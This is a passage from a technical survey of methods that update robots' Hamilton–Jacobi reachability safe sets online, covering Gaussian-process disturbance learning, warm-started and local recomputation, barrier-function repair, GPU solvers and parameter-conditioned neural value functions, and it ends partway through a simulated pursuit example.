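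These models did not learn during the trials, so the results show what happens when a filter is applied to a policy that was not trained for it. A robot that learns online can collect data in the unfamiliar positions, as the quadrotor and the four-legged robots did in simulation. How often it reaches those positions depends partly on the safe set. A filter that assumes a disturbance of 1.5 when the real one is 0.3 intervenes unnecessarily in many states, and each of these interventions takes the robot away from the behaviour it was trained on.

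## Learning the disturbance from flight data and recomputing the safe set

A robot could avoid many of these unnecessary interventions by measuring the disturbance while it operates and recomputing its safe set from the measurements. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, did this with a quadrotor learning to control its altitude. They knew of no earlier robot that had learned its worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety. Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, objected that this method had no principled way to handle outliers, sensor noise or states the drone had not visited. They added a statistical model to handle these, and a check during flight on whether the current safe set still fits the measurements. Fisac and colleagues extended the theory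 and experiments in 2017, and the 2014 and 2017 papers together are the first full attempt to update a safe set from a robot's own measurements.

### From measurements to a new safe set

In its simplest form, the framework splits the robot's motion into a part that the engineers know and a part that they don't:

ẋ = g(x, u) + d(x)

Here g is the engineers' model and d is the disturbance. In the reachability game, the disturbance may take any value within its bound at any moment. The framework instead assumes the real disturbance is a fixed but unknown function of the state, so a drone that returns to the same height at the same speed experiences the same disturbance again. Without an assumption like this, past measurements would be of little use for predicting the disturbance on the next flight.

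The robot then repeats the following loop.

1. Record the state and the action, estimate the actual rate of change of the state, and subtract the rate that g predicts. The remainder is a measurement of d at that state. If the delivery robot commands 4 m/s² of braking and slows by only 3.8, the gap is 0.2.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the gaps. This is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point.
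3. At each grid point, take the interval that contains d(x) with a probability of 95 per cent. This interval becomes the new disturbance bound D̂(x) at that point.
4. Solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation again with D̂(x) in place of the old bound.
5. Load the new V and the new safe actions into the filter, and go on collecting data.

The Gaussian process rests on the idea that similar states have similar disturbances. A function called the kernel specifies how similar:

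k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp( −½ (x − x′)ᵀ L⁻¹ (x − x′) )

The number σ_f is the typical size of the disturbance, and the matrix L sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance in height and in speed. Given measured gaps d̂ at the states X, the model predicts

mean(x) = k(x, X) [K + σ_n² I]⁻¹ d̂

σ²(x) = σ_f² − k(x, X) [K + σ_n² I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

where K holds the kernel values between the measured states and σ_n is the size of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured gaps. For a disturbance with a single component, the 95 per cent interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96σ.

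If σ_f is 1 m/s², the noise σ_n is 0.1, and the drone has made a single measurement of 0.8, the interval at the measured state runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. One characteristic length away, it runs from −1.08 to 2.04. Three lengths away, it is almost exactly ±1.96, the interval the drone would have with no measurements. The bound is therefore tight only near states the drone has visited. The software refits σ_f, σ_n and L to each batch of data by choosing the values that make the measurements most probable.

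The loop solves the problem described in the previous section because it adds the new data before the sweeps. For the delivery robot, evidence of a smaller disturbance now shortens the stopping distance, and evidence of a wet strip makes the filter brake earlier, while the robot is still on the dry floor.

### Checking the guarantee between recomputations

Fisac and colleagues write that recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes and sometimes has to happen offline. During that time the robot relies on intervals fitted to older data, which new measurements may already contradict. The framework therefore tests the current guarantee at every control step and lets the filter intervene early if the test fails.

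Early intervention helps because, by the level-set result from the previous section, the safe action can keep V from falling below any level on which the bound is right. Suppose the drone is at V = 0.6. V changes continuously along the drone's path, so it must pass through every value between 0.6 and 0 before the drone leaves the safe set. If the bound is right on just one of these levels, a safe action that takes over at 0.6 and stays in control will keep V from falling below that level, whether or not we know which level it is. A filter that waits until V = 0 can rely only on the bound being right at that level.

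The stronger of the two tests in the 2017 paper asks for exactly this condition. It computes a global confidence,

γ(x) = probability, given all data so far, that for some α between 0 and V(x) the disturbance lies within D̂ at every state where V = α

and the filter imposes the safe action when γ falls to a chosen threshold. If the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly, this gives a lower bound on the probability that the robot stays safe for all time.

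γ is hard to compute. A level set contains infinitely many states, so the software has to sample points on it and find the probability that all their intervals hold at once. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods can do this efficiently for only about 25 points. The software can divide these points among several levels, or give each level its own 25 points and keep the best result as a cautious estimate. They judged that even the second version requires too much computation for the onboard computers of some mobile robots.

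The cheaper test considers only the state the robot is in now:

λ(x) = probability, given all data so far, that d(x) lies within D̂(x)

applied action = the learned action, if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀; the safe action, otherwise

Right after a recomputation, λ is 0.95 everywhere because the software chose the intervals to give that value, so the threshold λ₀ must be below 0.95. Suppose that at some state the old data gave a mean of 0 and a σ of 0.5, so the interval is ±0.98. New measurements move the mean to 0.8 and leave σ unchanged. The best estimate is still inside the interval, but the probability that the true disturbance is inside has dropped to 0.64. With λ₀ at 0.8, the filter would have intervened earlier, when the mean passed about 0.56. With a higher threshold, the filter detects more errors in the model but also interrupts the learning policy over smaller discrepancies.

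What the local test guarantees is modest. With a probability of at least λ(x), the safe action keeps V from falling at this moment. The test does not examine the states the robot is heading for, so its value depends on how much warning the robot gets. If the true disturbance is inside its interval by a margin m, the bound stays correct for at least

Δt = m / ((r_d + r_D) c)

where r_d and r_D limit how quickly the disturbance and the interval change from one state to the next, and c limits how quickly the state itself changes. A disturbance that builds up gradually leaves time to react. The wet strip leaves none, because the disturbance jumps at its edge, and the delivery robot can measure the wet floor only when it is too late to stop. The framework's theory excludes such jumps by assuming that d has a limited slope, but a real floor may not comply.

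The 2014 version used a simpler signal, the distance of the latest measured disturbance from the edge of its interval, scaled so that 1 is the middle of the interval and 0 is the edge. When this distance fell to 0.1, the filter raised its switching threshold from V = 0 to the current value of V and kept it there until the next recomputation. The 2017 version returns control to the learning policy as soon as confidence recovers, if V is still positive.

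### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors in a room with motion-capture cameras. The safety model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed:

rate of change of altitude = vertical speed

rate of change of vertical speed = k_T u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

The action u is the thrust, which ranges from 0 to 1. The engineers found the constants k_T and k₀ by running the motors with the drone on a scale. The failure set was the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. A separate on-board controller kept the drone level and horizontally in place, so the learning algorithm and the filter controlled only its vertical motion. All the learning and safety software ran on a laptop connected wirelessly to the drone.

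One flight tested the basic filter without any updating. The safe set came from a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², and every weight in the learning policy started at zero. The drone was supposed to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. It started in mid-air and fell, because a policy with zero weights commands no thrust. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and the drone came to a hover just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the filter and the policy, and these overrides slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds, the policy could make the drone climb. The drone never crashed, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following its target, with the filter intervening only during steep descents.

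Akametalu and colleagues had already proposed remedying the flickering by adding to the learning objective a penalty that grows without limit as V approaches the switching threshold. In their simulation of a cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving its track, the penalty made learning faster and overrides rarer.

The next flight used the complete framework, with the same target and initial bound but hand-tuned starting weights. After 10 seconds the software fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a second safe set. This took about 2 seconds, and the filter switched to the new set at 12 seconds. The new set was too permissive, which Fisac and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data. Soon afterwards the drone measured disturbances close to the edge of their intervals, and the local test triggered the safe action several times, which kept the drone from following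 its target down towards the floor. A third safe set, based on the first 20 seconds of data, was larger than the original but smaller than the faulty one. The drone then resumed its descents, and the local test did not interrupt it again.

The fourth and final safe set contained the drone's whole trajectory, including the part flown before the set was computed. Some of that trajectory lay outside the original set, so the framework had allowed states that the fixed filter would have forbidden. But the flight also shows that an update can make a guarantee worse. For roughly ten seconds, the filter used a safe set that was less trustworthy than the one it had replaced, and only the local test compensated for this. The 2014 experiments followed the same pattern, with an over-optimistic second set and a third set between the first two.

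In the last experiment, a lighter drone followed a slow wave up and down, with a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s² that amply covered normal conditions. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew at the drone from the side and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The software did not recompute the safe set. Without the local test, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. With the test, the filter detected the discrepancy near the floor, imposed the safe action, and kept the drone out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

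The fan blew sideways, but the safety model does not include sideways motion. The drone used some of its thrust to stay level and in place, and this appeared in the vertical motion as an unexplained force. Measuring the gap between predicted and observed motion can therefore reveal effects whose cause the model leaves out. The conditions also suited the local test because the airflow strengthened gradually as the drone descended, so the old bound could still be right higher up.

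Akametalu and colleagues ran a harsher comparison in 2014. They set the initial bound to a tenth of the cautious one in their other experiment, so that it failed to cover the real disturbance. Their safety model also included rotor speed as a third state variable. The drone without a check hit the ground twice in a row. On the other drone, the check detected that the bound was wrong wherever the drone flew, so the drone retreated to the state with the highest known V and stayed there until the software had computed a new safe set.

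These demonstrations on a handful of flights show that the loop can run on real hardware and that the in-flight check can prevent crashes. They do not give a failure rate or show whether the loop would work with a full quadrotor model.

### What the 95 per cent covers

The 95 per cent figure applies to the interval at each state separately, but the guarantee requires the bound to hold at every state on a level set. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the probability that all 25 intervals hold would be 28 per cent. Neighbouring errors in a Gaussian process are strongly correlated, so the actual probability is higher, but still below 95 per cent. The global test accounts for this, but the experiments used the local test, which does not.

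*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by choosing wider intervals. The method draws many random functions from the fitted Gaussian process and finds each one's largest error on the grid, measured in standard deviations. It then picks a multiplier β large enough to cover 99 per cent of these largest errors. The resulting safe set lies inside the true one with at least 99 per cent probability, to within the grid's resolution.

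This made the bound much wider. In a test with two state variables, β was 5.3, whereas a 95 per cent guarantee at a single state would need about 2.4. The computed set still contained 71 per cent of the truly safe states. A stricter version, which also covers the states between the grid points, needed a β of 7.3 and contained 55 per cent. These results come from simulation with noise-free measurements. The researchers drew the true dynamics from the same kind of Gaussian process that the method assumes, and on a real robot the guarantee depends on how well that assumption holds.

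Each of these probabilities also applies to a single computed set. A robot that replaces its safe set many times risks a new error each time, and these probabilities don't account for that repeated risk.

### What later work changed

The loop learns one of the four inputs to the safety computation, the disturbance bound, which also covers any modelling error that acts like an added force. The control limits and the failure set stay as the engineers defined them. Fisac and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the disturbance does not depend on the robot's action. Brakes that fade under hard use would break this assumption, because the disturbance would then depend on how hard the robot brakes.

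Oh, Kim and colleagues drop the assumption, and they no longer need the model g. Their Gaussian process describes the robot's entire motion as a function of state and action. When the solver needs the rate at which V changes, it uses

max over u in U of [ ∂V/∂x · mean(x, u) − β × (the standard deviation of ∂V/∂x · f(x, u)) ]

which favours actions that are both good for safety and well supported by data.

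In *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) had earlier computed safe sets without a model or probabilities. They assume a limit on how quickly the motion produced by an action can change with the robot's state, so an action the robot has already taken must produce nearly the same motion from a nearby state. The solver assumes the worst case within that tolerance. In their example with a tiltrotor, an aircraft that hovers and then tilts its rotors to fly forwards, each experiment stayed inside the current safe set, and its data enlarged the set for the next one. Oh, Kim and colleagues reply that such a limit is hard to establish from finite data, and that a single limit for all states makes the safe set too small.

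In the original framework, the robot collects data wherever its task takes it, which may not be where they are needed for the safety computation. *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (Fedorov and Candelieri, 2018) addressed this by periodically giving a simulated pendulum a new target, the safe state where the Gaussian process was most uncertain. It also replaced the game against a worst-case disturbance with a search for the actions most likely to keep the pendulum within its limits.

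The most persistent criticism of this approach has been that it handles only a small number of state variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) used faster solvers to extend safe-set updates to a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, gave up Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because it required too much computation. They flew a small real drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, using a safety model with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. A regression model used the drone's most recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and spread of the disturbance over the next few steps. They set the disturbance bound at the predicted mean plus or minus three standard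 deviations.

Their software then enclosed the states the drone could reach in zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that a computer can add and transform with little computation. The filter allowed an action only if the reachable states avoided the walls and the drone could still return from them to where it was. Hadjiloizou and colleagues report that this restricted the learning policy less than a fixed worst-case bound did, without compromising safety. However, zonotopes require a linear approximation of the drone's dynamics, and the prediction relies on disturbances being well-behaved. They say the method doesn't cover a person suddenly pushing the drone.

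Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, a dissertation, tried to avoid full recomputation by correcting V only where the robot goes. When the robot reaches the boundary of its safe set, the filter applies the safe action and the software observes the next state x′. It then moves the stored value at the old state x towards

min { l(x), V(x′) }

This corrects the value at a single state, which the wet strip example showed to be dangerous. It can work here because Akametalu uses it only when the real disturbance stays within the original bound. V then starts out too low everywhere, including at x′, so the corrected value should still be conservative, apart from grid errors. This argument fails if the disturbance exceeds the original bound.

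In a simulation, a drone with an unknown load had to follow a path that left its original safe set. With the local corrections, it eventually followed the path as accurately as a drone that had the exact safe set from the start. Akametalu also simulated a pursuit game with four state variables, in which the defender assumed the attacker could move twice as fast as it really could. Without corrections, the defender guarded its goal and the game ended in a draw. With them, it learned it could safely chase the attacker, and caught it after 3.4 seconds. Each correction took about 0.17 seconds, while recomputing the whole safe set, with 31 grid points for each variable, took 26 minutes.

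## Making recomputation fast enough to run during operation

Fisac and colleagues recomputed a safe set in about 2 seconds for a quadrotor model with two state variables, while Akametalu needed 26 minutes for a pursuit game with four. Since 2019, researchers have cut such times by reusing the previous solution, splitting the problem into smaller ones, updating only part of the grid, and writing faster solvers for graphics processors.

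### Starting from the previous solution

The grid procedure normally begins by storing l, the present distance from failure, at every point, but l is a poor first guess for a fast robot because it ignores speed. The V from the previous computation is usually closer to the answer, because a new measurement tends to change the safe set only a little. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) started from this old V instead of l, which is called a warm start, and then ran the usual sweeps with the new inputs.

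Earlier work had used a discount factor to make the sweeps converge from any starting function, but this could make them very slow. Herbert and colleagues left out the discount factor and proved two results about what the sweeps produce without it.

First, the final answer is always conservative. A warm start changes only the controller's score in the reachability game, which becomes the lower of two values, the smallest l along the path and the old V at its end. The old V is normally no higher than l, and where it is higher, the first sweep lowers it to l, so the change can only lower the score. The new safe set therefore lies inside the true one or equals it.

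The second result is that the answer is exact if the starting function is nowhere below the true new V. Sweeps that start from the true V leave it unchanged, and starting higher cannot give a lower answer. The answer is therefore at least the true V, and by the first theorem it is at most the true V.

The old V meets this condition whenever the failure set grows, the actuators weaken or the disturbance increases. When the changes go the other way, the old V is too low, so the sweeps have to raise it, and they can get stuck below the true V. Herbert and colleagues produced such a case by starting from zero everywhere. Where the true V was positive, the stored function stayed at zero, because a flat function has no gradient for the controller to follow. They had to look hard for such failures, though, and almost every other starting function they tried led to the exact answer.

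The delivery robot is an example of both directions. Its old function was V = p − v²/5, where p is the distance to the wall and D = 1.5. If D falls to 0.3, full braking slows the robot at 3.7 m/s². The old formula's stopping distance, v²/5, then shrinks at a rate of 1.48v, while p shrinks at v. V therefore rises as the robot brakes, and each sweep raises the stored value until it reaches p − v²/7.4. If D rises to 3, the stopping distance shrinks at only 0.4v, so V falls as the robot brakes, and the sweeps lower the stored value until it reaches p − v²/2.

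If the robot learns that conditions are safer than it had assumed, every sweep gives a function between the old V and the true one, which the filter can use immediately. If it learns that conditions are more dangerous, the stored V is too high until the sweeps finish, so the robot has to wait for a usable result.

Herbert and colleagues timed recomputation for both kinds of change. The first six rows of the table are for a simple model whose only variables are position and speed, and the last two are for a quadcopter model with ten variables.

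| Change | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Larger failure set | 6.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Smaller failure set | 6.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Weaker control | 6.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Stronger control | 6.8 s | 6.1 s |
| Larger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s |
| Smaller disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s |
| Quadcopter, more mass and wind | 3.7 h | 2.8 h |
| Quadcopter, less mass and wind | 0.68 h | 0.67 h |

The reported 1.6-fold speedup from warm starting matches the average of the four rows with bad news. Over all eight rows, the average speedup is about 1.2-fold, and warm starting was slower in two.

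### Splitting the problem and refining the grid

The ten-variable quadcopter model is too large for a single grid, which would need about 98 quadrillion points at 50 per axis. Herbert and colleagues could solve it only because the model splits into three parts that can be solved separately. Near hover, tilting the drone forwards or backwards moves it in that direction, tilting it sideways moves it sideways, and thrust moves it up or down. Each horizontal direction has four variables (position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate), and the vertical direction has two. The three parts need about 12.5 million points in total.

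This decomposition gives the exact safe set only if each part contains everything needed to predict its motion. The failure set must also separate into these parts. Walls, a floor and a ceiling can be separated this way because each limits one direction, but a pillar in the middle of the room can't, because hitting it depends on both horizontal positions.

*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* combined decomposition and warm starting with a coarse grid. The solver first runs to convergence on widely spaced points, which quickly captures the broad changes in the safe set, and then uses the result as another warm start on a fine grid. On a 2015 laptop, updating the quadcopter's safe set for a new disturbance bound took 3.1 hours with decomposition alone, 22 minutes with a warm start added, and 2 minutes with the coarse grid as well.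 Adding the warm start cut the time by a factor of more than eight, compared with 1.3 in the earlier quadcopter test, so the gain evidently depends heavily on what has changed.

The researchers also simulated the whole loop. The drone was flying a figure of eight when a wind started in one corner of the room. The software restricted it to a smaller level set of the old V, estimated the new disturbance with a Gaussian process, and computed a new safe set. The update took 206.6 seconds on average, so the drone spent over three minutes in the restricted region. That is acceptable only if the old disturbance bound still holds on the boundary of some smaller region, and after the wind changes there may be no such region.

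### Updating only where something has changed

These methods still recompute every point of the grid, even when the robot has learned about only a small part of it. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, studied a robot that enters a building without a map. Their software treats all unseen space as an obstacle. As the robot moves, its camera or lidar (a laser range sensor) reveals free space, so the failure set shrinks and the safe set can grow.

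They update V with a queue of grid points:

1. Put every point that the sensor has newly shown to be free into the queue, along with its neighbours.
2. Set V to l at the newly free points, and keep the old V everywhere else.
3. Update V at the points in the queue for one short time step.
4. Remove the points whose value did not change.
5. Add the neighbours of the points that remain, and repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty.

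The solver calculates the slope of V at each point from the values around it, so a change at one point can alter its neighbours, then their neighbours, until it no longer makes a difference. Using the queue would have avoided the mistake in the wet-strip example, because the correction would have reached the dry floor where the robot needed to start braking.

Bajcsy and colleagues proved that the warm-started safe set is never larger than the set from a full computation. They timed the methods on a simulated car with three state variables, using two sensors and two path planners, one based on random sampling and the other on smooth curves (splines). The table gives the average time per update.

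| Sensor and planner | Full computation | Warm start | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, spline | 51.7 s | 12.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Camera, sampling | 45.7 s | 26.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Lidar, spline | 25.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Lidar, sampling | 21.1 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s |

The local method made the update up to 77 times faster while wrongly treating no more than about half a per cent of the states as unsafe. The code ran in MATLAB without parallel computing, so it could be made faster still.

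A neural network planned the path from camera images for a real TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot. The robot cut a corner and hit a chair when it ran without the filter, but it avoided the chair and reached its goal when the filter was on. The researchers had mapped the room beforehand and revealed only the part within the camera's view, because building the map live was too slow and inaccurate.

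Slow updates are safe in this setting because seeing more of the building can only shrink the failure set. An old safe set stays valid, and a late update only keeps the robot out of space it could have used. This holds only if the sensors make no mistakes within their range and nothing moves. If a person walks into a corridor that the map shows as empty, the failure set grows, and the old safe set may contain states from which a collision is unavoidable.

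### Repairing a barrier function while the robot runs

A warm start does not have to come from an earlier reachability computation. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, began with a candidate barrier function h, which an engineer might have derived by hand or trained as a neural network, and which might be wrong. Their method, REFINECBF, first lowers h to l wherever it is higher, and then repeats the update

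h_new(x) = min { l(x), h(x) + Δ · r(x) }

r(x) = max over u in U, min over d in D, of ∂h/∂x · f(x, u, d)

where Δ is a short time step and r(x) is the rate at which h changes under the best action and the worst disturbance. If the updates converge, r is nowhere negative, so some action can always keep h from falling and the set h ≥ 0 is control invariant. It also lies inside the largest safe set, by the same argument as for any warm start.

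In February 2026, Tonkens and colleagues ran this recomputation while the robot was moving. The solver outputs its latest h after every update, and the filter uses it at the next control step. Both take in new obstacles, actuator limits and disturbance bounds as they arrive. The filter therefore often works with an h that has not converged. Tonkens and Herbert had described each update as provably at least as safe as the previous one, but Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that this can fail. If the solver starts from an arbitrary h, the safe set may expand to include unsafe states.

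The paper's remedy is a more cautious version, SAFEADAPT-REFINECBF, which begins with a phase of retraction:

h_new(x) = h(x) + Δ · min { 0, r(x) }

This update can only lower h, so the safe set shrinks until it is control invariant. The solver then returns to the original update, which lets the set expand again. Expansion is now safe because the robot can reach the earlier invariant set from every added state without failing, and can stay there. Whenever a new obstacle, a weaker actuator or a larger disturbance might invalidate the set, the solver switches back to the update that can only shrink it. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the number of unsafe states labelled safe never increases from one update to the next.

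The theorem concerns the labels, and the robot may already be too close to the wall to stop. If someone mops the floor when the delivery robot is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it needs 2.0 metres to stop, and no update can prevent a collision. Even when the robot starts further away, it travels 4 metres if the new safe set takes 2 seconds to converge, so it must detect the wet floor at least 6 metres from the wall to be sure of having the finished set while it can still stop. The intermediate functions might make it brake earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will be early enough.

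### Patching only the boundary

REFINECBF updates the whole grid, which is wasteful if h is nearly right. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) presents HJ-PATCH, a method that uses the fact that a set's control invariance depends only on its boundary.

1. Mark every grid point where h is close to zero.
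2. Apply the retraction update to the marked points.
3. Keep the marks where h fell, mark the neighbours of those points too, and drop any point that is no longer near the boundary.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no marks remain.

If HJ-PATCH terminates, it has provably found the largest control invariant subset of the original safe set, at least at the resolution of the grid. A robot using HJ-PATCH alone can never add states to its safe set, even when new information shows that more states are safe.

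The 2023 tests were all in simulation and used neural barrier functions for two simplified quadcopters, one with four state variables and one with six. The table shows the share of flights that broke a limit when the filter used the original function, the patched one, or one refined on the whole grid. Either a neural network or a standard linear controller proposed the actions.

| | Original | HJ-PATCH | REFINECBF |
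|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables, neural policy | 66.1% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Four variables, linear controller | 52.7% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Six variables, neural policy | 2.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Six variables, linear controller | 57.3% | 0.7% | 16.2% |

HJ-PATCH needed about 14 times fewer point updates than REFINECBF with four variables and 100 times fewer with six. Neither method eliminated violations, and the researchers attribute this to the coarse grids they had to use to keep the full computation feasible. In one case, refining the whole grid made the learned function worse, raising violations from 2.3 to 6.1 per cent. On a much simpler car-following problem with two variables and a fine grid, patching reduced failures from 51 in 100 to none.

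### Tests with new obstacles and wind

For the 2026 paper, Tonkens and colleagues first simulated a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot. It discovered two obstacles with a short-range lidar and could not drive slower than 0.1 m/s. Each obstacle had its own valid barrier function, but enforcing both at once still led to collisions, because an action that avoids one obstacle can make the other unavoidable. Solving the full reachability problem from scratch was too slow. REFINECBF was also too slow on an ordinary processor, but fast enough on a graphics processor. HJ-PATCH did not need a graphics processor and avoided a collision in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, the robot crashed, possibly because new functions reached the filter late.

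All the hardware tests used REFINECBF and models with four state variables. A desktop computer with a graphics processor updated h two to five times a second, while the filter ran at 50 Hz.

In the first test, the researchers knocked a block into the path of a real Jackal. The robot backed up and found another way to its goal, with consistent results over five trials. In the second, a small quadcopter flew around a large obstacle and avoided another one hidden behind it in all ten trials, and h converged again in under 2 seconds. In the third, the quadcopter flew through a narrow passage where a fan was blowing, succeeding in nine trials out of ten. A comparison version that received no information about the changes crashed every time. This shows that the information was necessary, but not how the method compares with other ways of using it.

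The second test, on a quadcopter, treated unseen space as free, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues treated it as occupied. Treating it as free lets the robot take direct routes, but any correction to that assumption reveals an obstacle, so a late update can cause a crash.

The sensing was also easier than it would be outside a laboratory, because motion-capture cameras supplied the robot's state and the obstacle and wind sensors were simulated.

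### Solving the whole problem at the control rate

A fast enough solver would reduce the need to reuse the old solution. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents one for graphics processors that handles two, three or four state variables. It uses the standard numerical scheme, and most of the speedup comes from the programming. Each stage of a time step runs as a single program on the chip, intermediate results stay out of main memory, and an algebraic rearrangement replaces 13 slow divisions with one.

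The solver also uses 32-bit numbers, which made it 21 to 33 times faster than 64-bit numbers did. This did not change which cells it classed as safe in two and three dimensions, and in four dimensions it reclassified at most 0.1 per cent of cells. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain.

The table shows how many complete solutions the solver computed per second on a workstation and on a Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded computer for robots.

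| Problem | Cells per axis | Workstation | Embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in steady wind, 2 variables | 200 | 147 Hz | 54 Hz |
| Pursuit between two aircraft, 3 variables | 51 | 112 Hz | 35 Hz |
| The same pursuit | 101 | 9.8 Hz | 2.8 Hz |
| Pursuit between two vehicles, 4 variables | 31 | 61 Hz | 19 Hz |
| The same pursuit | 51 | 4.5 Hz | not measured |

With 41 cells per axis, the aircraft problem ran at 66 Hz on the embedded board, which is fast enough for a filter to recompute V at every control step. The most widely used comparable solver was 6 to 17 times slower on the same workstation.

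There are two caveats to relying on these rates for safety. The aircraft solution that Weekly and Bayen checked against the reference looks only two seconds ahead, and a robot that can avoid failure for two seconds may still be unable to avoid it after that. They also have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter. Their closed-loop demonstration simulated six drones fighting wildfires, with the solver computing which drone could reach each place first in changing wind. Each update took 4 milliseconds on the workstation and about 10 on the embedded board. Weekly and Bayen say the most direct check of their central claim would be a test with a real filter, under disturbances that shift during the mission.

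### The limit on state variables

The number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 31 cells per axis, four variables need 31⁴, or about 0.9 million cells, and six need 31⁶, or about 890 million, which is 961 times as many. If the solver's time grew in proportion, the 16 milliseconds it needs for four variables would become about 16 seconds for six. The actual time would probably be longer, because the six-variable table takes up 3.5 gigabytes and no longer fits in the chip's fast memory. For the full twelve-variable model of a quadrotor, one copy of the table would take up about 3 billion gigabytes.

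Even a grid with 31 cells per axis is coarse. In a room 6 metres wide, each cell is about 19 centimetres across. When the delivery robot's disturbance bound fell from 1.5 to 0.3, its stopping distance at 2 m/s changed by 26 centimetres, or about 1.4 cells.

Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations for systems with more than four variables. Local updates save time but do not remove the limit on system size either, because the computer still has to store the whole table. Tonkens and Herbert expected memory, more than processing speed, to stop REFINECBF from handling larger systems.

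### Where the new inputs come from

In *Updating Safety Online*, a lecture for a course on embodied AI safety, Bajcsy lists new constraints, changed dynamics, changed control authority and uncertainty about the environment as reasons to update a safe set during operation. A solver can handle any of these once someone has expressed it as a new f, U, D or l, but none of the solvers described here can discover it.

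In the experiments, the solver usually received its new inputs from outside, and they were close to perfect. Herbert and colleagues specified the quadcopter's new mass and wind themselves. For the fan test, Tonkens and colleagues had fitted a disturbance bound to each fan speed in advance, so the drone only had to select the right one. The wildfire simulation gave its solver the complete wind field.

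Where the robot had to estimate the disturbance, the estimation took longer than the recomputation. In a simulation with two state variables, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees* cut the recomputation time after a change in the wind from 2.43 seconds to 0.71. The total delay hardly changed, because the drone spent most of it collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. A faster solver cannot correct a wrong estimate either. If the delivery robot's software recomputes its safe set 112 times a second with D = 1.5, it calculates a stopping distance of 0.80 metres every time, even on a wet floor where the robot needs 2.0.

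## Precomputing many safe sets and selecting one during operation

A robot needs no fast solver if engineers have already solved the safety problem for every condition it is likely to meet. It can then look up the solution that matches its latest measurements. For the delivery robot, this means keeping D as an input of V instead of fixing it at 1.5:

V(p, v, D) = p − v² / (2(4 − D))

When the robot measures a new D, it puts that value into the same formula. Most robots have no such formula, but *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) shows how to train a neural network to use instead.

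### Parameters as extra state variables

The method treats each quantity that might change as one more state variable, called a parameter and written β. It could be the strength of the wind, the size of an obstacle or the control authority, meaning how hard the robot can brake or steer. Unlike position or speed, β stays constant in the model:

ẋ = f(x, u, d), with u in U(β) and d in D(β)

β̇ = 0

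Since β never changes, solving this larger problem amounts to solving a separate reachability game for each value of β. Each solution is complete, so switching to the solution for a new value of β updates V at every state the change affects, including states far from where the robot took the measurement. The correction to the wet strip failed because it did not update V at all the affected states.

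On a grid, each parameter adds an axis, just as a state variable does, so with 31 cells per axis a single parameter makes the table 31 times larger. Borquez and colleagues therefore used DeepReach, which trains a network on the variational inequality, and gave the network β as an input along with the state and time. The training program draws random states and values of β, then computes the corresponding control limits, disturbance bound and margin l for each sample. In operation, one evaluation of the network gives V and its slopes for the current β, and the filter derives the safe action from the slopes.

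### The engine failure and the moving landing pad

The first test was a simulated pursuit with three state variables and one parameter, the evader's maximum turning rate. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics processor, barely longer than training for a single fixed turning rate.

Both vehicles move at 0.75 m/s, and the evader has to travel north while staying more than 0.25 metres from the pursuer. The evader can normally turn at up to 5 radians per second and the pursuer at up to 3. Then an engine failure cuts the evader's limit to 2.5, and its current state becomes unsafe.

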